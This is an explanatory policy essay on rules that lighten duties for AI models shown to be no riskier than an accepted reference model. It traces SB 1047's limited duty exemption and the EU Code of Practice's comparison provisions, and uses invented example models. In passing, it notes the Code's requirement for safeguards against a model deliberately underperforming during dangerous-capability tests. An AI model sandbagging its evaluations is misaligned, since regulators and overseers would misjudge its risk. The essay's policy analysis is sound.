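# Lighter rules for AI models that are no riskier than an already accepted model

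## What these rules do and why lawmakers consider them

A reference-model provision lightens a developer's duties for a new AI model if the developer can show that the model is no riskier than a specified earlier one. Suppose a company spends months testing its largest model for dangerous abilities, judges the risk acceptable and puts the model on the market. Later it releases a smaller version that costs less to run and does slightly worse at almost everything. A reference-model provision could spare the company from repeating every test. The two main examples are the "limited duty exemption" in early 2024 drafts of SB 1047, a Californian bill, and the concept of a "similarly safe or safer model" in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code).

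### What a full assessment takes

Both texts deal with very capable general-purpose models, which developers train on huge amounts of data and which can perform many unrelated tasks. In July 2025, the experts who drafted the Code's safety and security chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, in a statement that accompanies the chapter's full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The concern is what EU law calls systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers must always examine under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

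The cheapest way to look for such a danger is a capability benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Testers can run the same benchmark on two models and compare the scores. But a score depends on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's full capability. A model that fails a hacking task from a bare prompt may pass it with software tools, more computing time per answer or some extra training. The Code calls for elicitation at least as good as a relevant attacker could manage, and for techniques that guard against a model underperforming on purpose during a test.

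Other methods are slower. In red-teaming, people attack the model to make it misbehave. In a human uplift study, researchers measure whether people do a harmful task better with the model than without it. In an independent external evaluation, the testers are qualified and do not depend on the developer, financially or otherwise.

Testing is part of a wider set of duties to assess risk, mitigate it and report on both. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a Signatory (a company that has signed the Code) identifies the risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It also sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, with its reasons for proceeding, its test results and at least five random samples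 of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. CSET points out that the company itself chooses how much risk is acceptable, though it must set the level in advance.

### The five parts of a reference-model provision

Anyone who drafts a provision of this kind has to settle five things.

1. The reference. This is the earlier model that serves as the baseline. It could be the developer's own, a rival's, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers know their own models far better than they know anyone else's.
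2. Who accepted the reference's risk. A regulator might have approved it, or the developer might have judged its own model safe, as in the Californian drafts. It is also possible that nobody decided anything, and that the model has merely been on the market for some time without a known disaster.
3. The comparison. The drafter has to say what the developer must compare (benchmark scores, safeguards, the ways in which harm could come about) and how large a difference still counts as none.
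4. The duties lifted. These can be as narrow as one round of outside testing or as broad as nearly everything in the law.
5. What happens if the reference proves unsafe. Relief might end at once, end after a grace period (six months under the EU Code) or simply continue because nobody wrote a rule for the case.

These choices depend on one another. A loose comparison does little damage if the developer is excused only from publishing a summary. But when the developer is excused from most of its duties, protection depends almost entirely on the comparison and on the decision to accept the original model, so a rule that is lax about both is closer to a general exemption.

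### Comparative and absolute claims

"Model B is no riskier than model A" is a comparative claim. "Model B's risk is acceptable" is an absolute one, and it is the claim that the public cares about. To get from one to the other, write R for a model's risk under present conditions and T for the highest acceptable risk:

> R(B) ≤ R(A)
>
> R(A) ≤ T, and therefore R(B) ≤ T

Comparing the models shows only that the new model, B, is no riskier than the accepted model, A (R(B) ≤ R(A)). If A was too dangerous to release, B could be considerably less dangerous and still be too dangerous to release. To show that A's risk is acceptable (R(A) ≤ T), the developer has to rely on its earlier assessment of A, which is a judgement made at that time. The argument therefore works only if A's risk was acceptable then and no change in conditions has increased it since.

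The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists circumstances in which a Signatory must revisit its earlier justification for a model. These include access to additional tools, more computing power at the time of use, new kinds of use, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. Most of these can overturn the justification even if the model's parameters haven't changed.

The smaller, cheaper model in the opening case may bring such a change with it. A lower price tends to bring more use, and the drafters count the number of users and the ability to run a model at high volume among the possible sources of systemic risk. A benchmark measures what a model can do on a task. It carries no information about how many people will run the model, or how many copies. For a risk such as mass manipulation, where volume matters directly, B could score below A on every test and still do more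 harm in total. (For help with a biological weapon the effect is probably weaker, since much depends on the most capable answer that a determined person can extract.)

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises a broader version of this doubt, about the EU's AI Act as a whole. It argues that the Act tacitly assumes a model's risk profile stays fairly stable after release, and that this assumption holds less reliably for agents, meaning systems that pursue complex goals over time with little human oversight. A reference-model provision depends on this assumption more than most rules do, because it can justify lighter rules for B only if A's risk profile stays stable.

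### The case for relief, and the main worry

The principled argument for relief is that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. Samwald and colleagues state this principle in the recitals of the Code and add that Signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to the risks of the model. If a developer has tested a strong model thoroughly and found that it gives no serious help with nerve agents, a second full study on a weaker related model will seldom reveal anything new.

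Qualified evaluators are also scarce, because they need to know both machine learning and a field such as virology. As a guide to qualifications, the Code suggests a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed an established evaluation method, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. It also suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. At that pace, one team evaluating the four compulsory risks in turn would need about 16 weeks, although several teams could work in parallel. The drafters evidently expected a shortage, because they let a Signatory proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not appoint any with adequate qualifications. Who counts as qualified is still under discussion, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers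 a workshop the AI Office held on the question.

Regulators are also short of staff. The drafting chairs urged the Commission to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Every full report on a minor variant takes time that staff could spend on a new frontier model.

The remaining argument is that lighter rules save developers money and time. For the largest companies, saving money seems the weakest argument, because a firm that can pay for training at this scale can usually pay for testing. Delay probably hurts it more. Lighter rules may also help safety. If a less capable variant brings the same regulatory burden as a flagship, developers have less reason to offer it, and customers who would have been content with the weaker model keep using the stronger one.

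One basic worry, however, is that an error in assessing A carries over to B. Suppose a company sets its danger line at 50 points on a test of biological skill. Its testers fail to draw out A's full ability and record 40, when a determined user could get 60. They test B in the same way and record 38, when the true figure is 57. The company is right that B is weaker than A, but both models are over the line, and the paperwork for B relies on the mistake about A.

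How much this matters depends on the quality of the original assessments, and in 2025 there was reason to doubt it. CSET relayed a finding that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities with large-scale consequences, such as bioterrorism, and that even those tests appeared to lack validity. A provision that treats such an assessment of A as settled gives up a chance to correct it, because assessing B afresh would also have meant re-examining A.

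A second assessment is less likely to catch a missed danger if it isn't independent of the first, though. If an assessment misses a given danger one time in five, two independent assessments both miss it only one time in 25. But a company that repeats its own tests with its own staff and methods is hardly providing an independent check, and it will probably repeat the mistake. Skipping those repeat tests loses little compared with skipping outside evaluators, who may bring different methods and have no stake in the answer. However, outside evaluators are scarce, and relief is supposed to reduce the
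demand for them.

### The legal setting

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act legally requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure.

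Whether a provider falls under Article 55 usually depends on how much computation was used to train its model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk. The provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant of a general-purpose AI model still counts as general-purpose AI, so its size alone does not exempt it from the Act.

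Demand for relief is likely to grow, partly because the threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, even as frontier models advance. The drafting chairs wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, and they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Many of those models will be far less capable than the leading ones.

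The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The signatories on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Article 55 attaches a presumption of conformity to European harmonised standards, which are separate from the Code, and the Code's statement of objectives includes a caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity".

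The reference-model clause is in the Code and not in Article 55, so a Signatory that uses it takes a shorter route to demonstrating compliance but still has all four statutory duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026. In the first year, the AI Office treated Signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

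California's SB 1047 would have worked differently, because it would have put both the duties and the exemption in a state statute. Legislators deleted the exemption before they passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. No developer ever relied on the exemption.

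## California's exemption as drafted, February to May 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. His first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), placed many safety duties on developers of very large models. It exempted a developer from most of them if the developer could make a "positive safety determination", its own finding that the model lacked certain dangerous abilities. The bill went through five amended versions before the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. All five kept the exemption, which was called the "limited duty exemption" from 16 April.

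The drafters wanted to burden only models that could cause mass harm. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a rule covering exactly those models is hard to write. The bill therefore used a size threshold to select models, and the determination exempted those that their developers judged harmless.

### Which models the bill covered

The February text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or any that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Wiener believed that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April. On that estimate, no existing model met the compute test.

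The bill included the performance-based alternative because training methods improve, so the same ability takes less computation each year. By the version of 20 March, it covered any model whose developer had used enough computing power to expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That standard stayed fixed at 2024. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year for the same result, reaching the covered level would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. Companies well behind the leaders would start to fall under the bill, so an exemption for models that trail the leaders would have mattered more every year.

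The dangerous abilities that concerned the drafters were "hazardous capabilities". A model had one if people could use it to enable any of these harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human;
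- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A model had a hazardous capability only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", so one that offered no more help than a library or a small chatbot didn't qualify. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data). A developer therefore couldn't rule out a hazardous capability just by showing that the finished product refused to help.

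To make the determination, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and consider how people might modify the model after training, such as by giving it tools or removing its safeguards.

### The duties lifted and the duties that remained

Without the determination, a developer had to do all of the following before it started training:

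- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by skilled attackers with large resources;
- build the means to shut the model down promptly, along with every copy in its control;
- follow all "covered guidance", which included government guidance and industry best practice;
- write a safety and security protocol, with tests described in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out;
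- send the protocol to the Frontier Model Division, a new office that the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology, and review it every year;
- hold off training if there remained an unreasonable risk that the model would cause one of the listed harms.

The developer had to test the model's capabilities after training. Before release, it had to add safeguards against misuse, make harmful actions traceable to the model and its user as far as reasonably possible, and set conditions for other companies that built on the model. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of mass harm remained. A senior officer also had to certify compliance every year.

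A developer that made the determination before training had none of these duties, although it had to use the applicable guidance in making the determination. This relief is at the broad end of the scale described in the previous section. The developer still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, publish a price schedule if it sold access, and respect the bill's whistleblower protections. It also had to periodically re-evaluate any safeguards it had put in place under the bill, though an exempt developer might have had almost no such safeguards.

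The duty to report incidents also shrank. In February, the theft of any covered model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) counted as an incident. By the California Legislature's text of 8 April, theft counted only if the model had no positive safety determination. This exclusion makes sense when the determination is correct, since stealing a harmless model does no great harm, but it also meant that a developer that had wrongly cleared a dangerous model would not have had to report its theft as such.

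The exemption applied to original models. A "derivative model", such as a modified copy of an existing one, needed no determination of its own, and the original developer's safeguards had to account for what others might build from its model. The drafts are less clear about a small model that a company trains partly on the outputs of its larger one. It isn't a copy, but it may not meet the bill's test for a new model, which had to be "entirely independently trained".

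### How the comparison worked

A developer could base the determination on a comparison with another model. The drafters changed the wording of this clause and the general standard for the exemption at different times:

| Text | Name of the device | Comparison with the reference | General standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Positive safety determination | Lower performance on all relevant benchmarks | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
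| 8 April | Positive safety determination | Lower performance on all relevant benchmarks and no greater general capability | Unchanged |
| 16 April | Limited duty exemption | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 5 June | Limited duty exemption | Lower performance on all relevant benchmarks and equal or lesser general capability | "Provide reasonable assurance" that there is no hazardous capability |

In all four texts, the reference model could be either a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or any model that already held the determination (or, later, the exemption). It didn't have to be the developer's own, so a company could in principle rely on a rival's model. But the company would have had to find out that the rival's model was exempt, and the bill set up no public register of exemptions.

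The option of comparing a model with one outside the bill's scope would rarely have helped developers. A model outside the scope was trained with less computation than the threshold and was not expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. A covered model that scored lower than this on everything would have to be large and surprisingly weak, perhaps because its developer had trained it inefficiently or on a narrow subject. Most developers behind the frontier would have needed to compare their model with a stronger one that was already exempt.

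The relevant benchmarks were those in the definition of a covered model. From March, these were the benchmarks commonly used to measure the *general* performance of leading models. The Judiciary Committee's staff asked who would decide which benchmarks qualified, and recorded Wiener's promise to make the definition clearer. They were asking about which models the bill covered, but the answer would also have determined which models could be exempt from its duties.

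The bill did not define "general capability". In February the phrase appeared in the description of a covered model, where it stopped a developer from escaping the bill because of one weak benchmark score. By 8 April the drafters had moved it from that description to the comparison, where it probably served as a backstop in case a model was plainly stronger than its reference in ways the standard benchmarks missed.

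The April wording is also awkward. Read literally, "does not have greater general capability than either" reference means that the model can't be more capable than the first or the second. The drafters presumably meant that meeting the test for one reference was enough, and the June wording, "equal or lesser", makes that reading easier.

### Three invented models

Suppose a company has trained a large general-purpose model called Alder, put it through full capability testing and obtained an exemption. Three other companies plan new covered models and want to use Alder as their reference. Everyone agrees that three benchmarks are relevant. The new models' scores on them are forecasts.

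| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Passes the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (reference) | 80 | 70 | 60 | |
| Birch | 74 | 66 | 55 | Yes |
| Cedar | 72 | 63 | 64 | No |
| Dogwood | 58 | 49 | 41 | Yes, on its face |

Birch trails Alder on every measure, and its developer has no reason to think it is more capable in some other way. The clause was written for this case. Birch's developer can certify the exemption and start training without repeating the work that Alder's developer did.

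Cedar is weaker than Alder overall but four points better at coding, so it does not meet the clause's requirement of lower performance on *all* relevant benchmarks. A tie on any benchmark would also have failed the requirement. Cedar's developer would have to take on the full duties, train the model and test it, and could still obtain the exemption if the tests went well. A lead in coding is a fair reason to look more closely, because cyberattacks were among the listed harms. But a lead in French grammar would also have failed the requirement if French grammar had been among the benchmarks.

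The word "all" also makes the result depend on how many benchmarks are on the list. A model slightly weaker than its reference might still have a 10% chance of beating it on any given benchmark by luck. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance that the model trails on every one is 0.9^5, or about 59%, with five benchmarks, and 0.9^20, or about 12%, with 20. Real benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, so the drop would be smaller, but a developer would still have had a reason to argue for a short list.

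Dogwood is the difficult case. Its developer plans to train it with more than 10^26 operations, mostly on biological data, and expects it to be mediocre at everything else. It passes the comparison easily because none of the three benchmarks measures biology, yet it might be much better than Alder at helping someone design a pathogen.

Whether Dogwood would have been exempt depends on how the comparison clause fits with the rest of the bill. The clause provided that a developer "may" make the determination if its model trails the reference, which reads like a safe harbour for any model that passes the comparison. But the definition of the exemption still referred to a developer that can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, and Dogwood's developer probably can't. The drafters could have settled the point with one more sentence, but as the bill stood, a court could have gone either way.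 The definition seems the better guide, because otherwise a developer could exempt a model that it knew to be dangerous.

The bill also barred developers from relying on an unreasonable determination, meaning one that was wrong because the developer had ignored a "reasonably foreseeable" risk or a foreseeable weakness in its testing. A risk was foreseeable if the developer of a comparable model, a government body, or an organisation cited by such a body had identified it by the time of release. This rule would probably have disqualified Dogwood if several companies had already built biological models and reported problems, but it would have given less protection for the first model of its kind, when nobody knows what to look for.

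Covered guidance was a more promising remedy. Developers had to incorporate it when they made the determination, so the Frontier Model Division could have told them to add a biology test for specialised models. This could have fixed the gap without a new law, provided that the Division noticed it in time.

### Can general benchmarks rule out a specific danger?

A model's general performance is arguably a rough guide to how dangerous it is. To help someone build a weapon, a model has to understand technical papers, plan many steps and work out why an attempt failed. A model that is generally worse at science, reasoning and coding will usually be worse at this too. If two companies train models in similar ways on similar data, and one model performs worse on every measure, it would be surprising if that model were the first to reach a dangerous level of capability.

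Wiener's own explanation of the compute threshold points to a weakness in the argument. In the statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, he said that computing power predicts a model's average performance well, but its performance on any individual task less reliably. A hazardous capability is closer to an individual task than to an average. The associations that opposed the bill, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, went further, claiming that "smaller and/or less performant models can present much greater risks" than larger ones. They were criticizing the definition of a covered model, and the analysis gives no example in support, but if they were right, the exemption had the same fault.

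The comparison was probably good evidence for a model like Birch and poor evidence for one like Dogwood. The two models differ in their training data, which the clause did not mention.

### Exemptions built on exemptions

Because an exempt model could serve as the reference for another, exemptions could form a chain. Alder obtains its exemption through testing, Birch relies on Alder, and a later model, Elm, relies on Birch. Nothing in the drafts limited the length of the chain or required anybody to go back and look at Alder again. (The EU Code deals with chains in its conditions for a safe reference model.)

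The permitted score can't rise along such a chain if the benchmarks stay the same, because each new model has to score lower than its reference. If Elm scores below Birch and Birch scores below Alder, Elm also scores below Alder, so Elm's developer could just as well have used Alder as the reference.

Benchmarks change because developers replace old ones once every good model scores near the top. Suppose that Birch's developer made its comparison in 2025 on knowledge, mathematics and coding. By 2027 the common benchmarks include one for operating a computer without supervision, on which Birch scores 50 and Elm 45. Alder would have scored 30 if anyone had tested it. Elm properly qualifies through Birch, yet it is considerably better than Alder, the only fully tested model in the chain, at an ability that matters for cyberattacks. The condition on general capability might exclude Elm, but it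 is unreliable because the term is undefined.

Any ability that the benchmarks miss can also increase from one model in the chain to the next. If Birch had been somewhat better at biology than Alder in ways the benchmarks missed, and Elm better than Birch, every certificate would still have been accurate about the scores.

A chain that began with Alder rested on thorough testing, but a chain could also begin with a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, and the bill specified no test for that. The bill also made no provision for Alder's exemption turning out to be wrong, and did not require the developers of Birch and Elm to revisit their certificates if it did.

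Despite these weaknesses, the design had a sensible purpose. Only developers at the frontier would have had to build a safety case from scratch, and everyone behind them could have used the result. It makes sense to concentrate testing on the next, larger model if the main fear is that it will be the first with a dangerous ability.

### A forecast made before training

The developer made its first decision before training began, so the clause covered a model that "will have" lower performance. For Birch, this meant predicting three benchmark scores from the planned computation, data and method.

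Deciding early whether a model was exempt could save a company money. Some of the duties applied during training, so a company that had to wait for the results would already have paid for the security, the shutdown system and the protocol. A company well behind the frontier could also be fairly confident that it would stay behind.

A developer that didn't obtain the exemption at this stage could still obtain it after training. It had to test the trained model under its protocol, and if the results allowed it to rule out a hazardous capability, the model was exempt from then on. This route was stronger because the developer had an actual model to examine and had to report its methods and results.

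But the bill required this test only of models that were not already exempt. A developer that had predicted low scores before training had no express duty to check its prediction afterwards, though the rule on errors described below gave it some incentive to do so. It is odd that the drafters let confident developers skip a test they required of cautious ones.

Throughout this period, the draft let the developer decide whether its model qualified. The developer would have sent the Frontier Model Division a certificate giving the basis for its conclusion, which the Division had no power to approve or reject. The certificate was "under penalty of perjury", so a developer that lied could have faced criminal charges. That threat is much less effective against optimistic forecasts that the developer sincerely believes, which are probably more common than deliberate lies.

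In the February text, the penalty of perjury applied to the certificate made before training but not to the one made after testing. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version of 16 April, extended it to the later certificate and to the annual certificates of developers without an exemption. The same version renamed the "positive safety determination" a "limited duty exemption" and made the determination optional, so that a developer "may", rather than "shall", determine whether its model qualified. The old name sounded like a finding that a model is safe, whereas the new one describes only a legal effect.

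### When the developer was wrong

By 20 March, the bill treated developers that made a "good faith error" about the exemption as compliant if they met two conditions. They had to report the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stop operating the model until they had met the duties they had skipped.

Suppose that Birch's developer expected a score of 55 on coding and the finished model scores 63. The developer discovers this on the tenth day, reports it on the twelfth and shuts Birch down. It then secures the weights, builds a shutdown system, writes a protocol and continues as an ordinary covered developer, with no penalty for the original mistake. The lack of a penalty made early decisions workable, because few companies would certify a forecast under penalty of perjury if any wrong forecast put them in breach.

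While Birch was in training, its developer had no duty under the bill to protect the weights against skilled attackers. If a thief took them then, security measures in the following month would not help. The public would have borne part of the harm from a wrong forecast, and that harm would have been greatest for the models whose forecasts were furthest off.

The 30 days also ran from the end of training, but people often discover a model's abilities much later. If a researcher found a dangerous ability in Birch after eight months, the developer could no longer use the rule for honest mistakes, and its position depended on whether the exemption had been unreasonable. If another company or a government body had already identified the problem by the time of Birch's release, the exemption gave no protection and the developer had breached the duties it skipped. The Attorney General could then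 seek up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

If nobody had identified the problem by then, the exemption was not unreasonable, and the bill provided no procedure for ending it. The developer would have had to report any incident that met the bill's definition, but no clause expressly required it to withdraw the exemption or retest the model. That seems too lenient. It is fair not to punish a developer for missing what everybody missed, but the bill could still have required it to take on the full duties once the danger was known.

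### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable assurance"

The bill that the Senate passed in May still required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The Legislature's amended text of 5 June, when the bill was before the Assembly, instead required a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The drafters added that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

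The change probably made the exemption easier to obtain. Reasonably excluding a possibility sounds close to proving a negative, and no amount of testing can show that a model has no hidden ability, whereas assurance is a matter of degree. After June, the exemption also used the same phrase as the section on safety protocols, which since February had required a developer without an exemption to give reasonable assurance that its protocol would prevent dangerous models or serious harm.

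The June text also replaced the performance-based alternative in the definition of a covered model with a cost test, so a model now had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The exemption's comparison clause still referred to the benchmarks relevant under that definition, but the definition no longer contained any. Developers would have had to wait for the Frontier Model Division's guidance on the exemption's benchmarks, which was due by 1 July 2026.

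The other change was to the definition of hazardous capability. A harm now had to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model "that does not ...". Help that people could already get from an exempt model no longer counted against a new one. This is harmless if every exempt model is safe, but suppose that Alder's testers had missed a real ability to help with nerve agents. A new model with the same ability would then legally have had no hazardous capability, because people could already get that help from Alder. Under the earlier drafts, a thorough assessment of the new model could still have led to the right legal result. Under the June definition, its developer could have found the ability, reported it accurately and still claimed the exemption, because of the mistake about Alder.

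## Why California dropped the exemption, and what later state laws did

The limited duty exemption lasted a little over four months. By June 2024, SB 1047 had reached the Assembly, California's lower house. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out amendments that removed the exemption, and it never returned to the bill.

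### The committee's reasons

The staff objected that developers could "self-certify" a model as harmless before training it. The staff found this confusing because the model did not yet exist. They quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Chamber argued that a developer has to train a model to test it, but couldn't train it until it had determined that the model was harmless. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop developers from training frontier models altogether.

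The Chamber had misread the bill. The early determination was optional, and a developer could still claim the exemption after training and testing. The real difficulty was limited to companies at the frontier. They had no stronger exempt model to compare theirs with, so in practice they had to meet the full duties at least until they finished testing.

The staff also objected on principle that the bill assumed models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset" of them. ("Fully" is an exaggeration, since exempt developers still had to report incidents.) But elsewhere in the same analysis they acknowledged the problem that the exemption was supposed to solve. They conceded that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove "completely harmless", and that in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when models a thousand times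 larger exist.

The committee's amendments would have let the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, change the compute threshold by regulation starting in 2027. A public body would then have decided for all models of a given size, instead of each developer deciding for its own model. This would have been slower and couldn't have separated a harmless general model from a dangerous biological one of the same size, but the regulator would have had no financial stake in the decision.

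The staff did not name anyone who had asked for the exemption to be removed. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, and the statements the staff quoted from them support the bill without mentioning the exemption. The Chamber had complained about the exemption, but as part of a case against the whole bill, and removing the exemption arguably left developers worse off because they lost an option and gained no freedom in return.

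### The argument over self-certification

Developers reasonably objected to signing a certificate that a model lacked a dangerous ability, since tests can't prove such an ability is absent. The trade associations warned of "harsh penalties", including possible criminal liability, for failing to meet vague requirements.

The complaint was weaker by June, when the standard had softened to reasonable assurance. Perjury also doesn't cover honest mistakes. Even without the exemption, the committee's text required certificates under penalty of perjury, one within 30 days of release and another every year. Officers would now swear mainly that the company had carried out its duties, which is easier to check than whether a model lacks an ability. They still had to describe the harms that the model might reasonably cause.

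Safety advocates worried that developers would be judging their own models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis with an open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who wrote that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter isn't about the exemption, but the same concern applies. The exemption was most valuable to a company whose model was close to the qualifying threshold. That company could either do months of extra work or certify that its model was exempt, and no regulator had the power to reject the certificate.

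Under the committee's replacement, the developer would still assess whether its own model could cause "critical harm", the term that replaced "hazardous capability", and accredited auditors wouldn't have to confirm its compliance until 2028. But the developer would now have all of the bill's duties whatever it concluded, whereas before June it could escape most of them by judging its model harmless.

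### What a harmless model now had to do

Suppose Birch, the invented model that scores lower than an exempt model on every benchmark, really is harmless. The table compares its developer's duties under the 5 June text (which has the exemption), the committee's version and the final bill.

| Duty | With the exemption | Committee's version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft and misuse | No | Yes | Yes |
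| Build a shutdown system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write a safety protocol and review it yearly | No | Yes, with a copy to the regulator | Yes, with a redacted copy made public |
| Assess the model before release | No | Yes | Yes, with records that let others repeat the tests |
| Add safeguards against critical harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obtain an outside audit | No | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
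| File statements with the state | One certificate, under penalty of perjury | After release and yearly, under penalty of perjury | After release and yearly, with no perjury clause |
| Report theft of the weights as a safety incident | No | Yes | Yes |

There is a serious case that dropping the exemption raised costs without making anyone safer. The first models to pass 10^26 operations would probably not have been able to cause mass harm, so the exemption would have applied to many models. A developer at the frontier would have had to test its model to earn the exemption, and if the tests had found a dangerous ability, the full duties would have applied anyway. If the model had passed, those duties would have guarded against harm it couldn't do. Companies behind the frontier lost the most, because they could no longer rely on a stronger exempt model and start training at once. They could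 still argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous, but only as part of a full compliance programme.

Security had to be "appropriate in light of the risks" and safeguards had to be reasonable, so both should have added only modest costs for a harmless model. The costs of the shutdown system, the protocol, the audits and the yearly filings would have depended less on the model's risk. If these had cost $2 million in total, that would have been at most 2% of the computing bill for any newly trained covered model, since a covered model had to cost more than $100 million to train. The committee's staff also pointed out that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. For a large company, the main burden would probably have been delay. The fixed costs would have been a greater burden for a newer company with one covered model. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group,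 was already complaining that the bill favoured the largest incumbents over newer companies that train their own models.

The claim that removing the exemption did nothing for safety is true only if developers would never have exempted the wrong model. How much protection the removal added depends on how a model would have qualified. If the developer had tested the model thoroughly, the June amendments added no new test, but they did add security and an eventual audit, which would have helped if the tests had missed something. If the developer had relied on a forecast that its model would trail another, the amendments required an assessment that would not otherwise have been required. The developer of Dogwood, the invented biology model, might have claimed the exemption because of the model's poor general scores. After June, the developer had to find out before release whether Dogwood could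 help someone make a weapon.

So most of the safety gain came from ending exemptions based on comparison with another model, and also ending those based on testing caused much of the downside. The committee could have kept the exemption for models that had passed a full set of tests and abolished only the version based on forecasts. That would have answered the objection about models that don't exist yet, but not the worry about developers judging their own models, unless an outside evaluator also had to confirm the results.

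### The final bill and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate agreed the next day. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had no exemption for harmless models and required "reasonable care" from developers instead of the reasonable assurance required in earlier versions.

An earlier model could still save a developer some paperwork. A developer that had filed its first statement of compliance for a covered model didn't have to file another when it released a "derivative", meaning a copy or lightly modified version of that model. It also didn't have to show that the derivative was as safe as the original. A fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model, with its own full set of duties, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

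The Legislature also closed a gap in the definition of harm. The 5 June text did not count help that people could already get from an exempt model, so a mistake about one model could excuse the next one. The committee replaced this with an exclusion for harm from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible", and its staff admitted that some of that information might have come from another advanced AI. The final text excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. The developer of a covered model therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that an earlier covered model already gave out instructions for a nerve agent.

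A court could still compare companies, but on their precautions rather than their models' capabilities. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, it could consider whether the developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models, and this could count for or against the developer.

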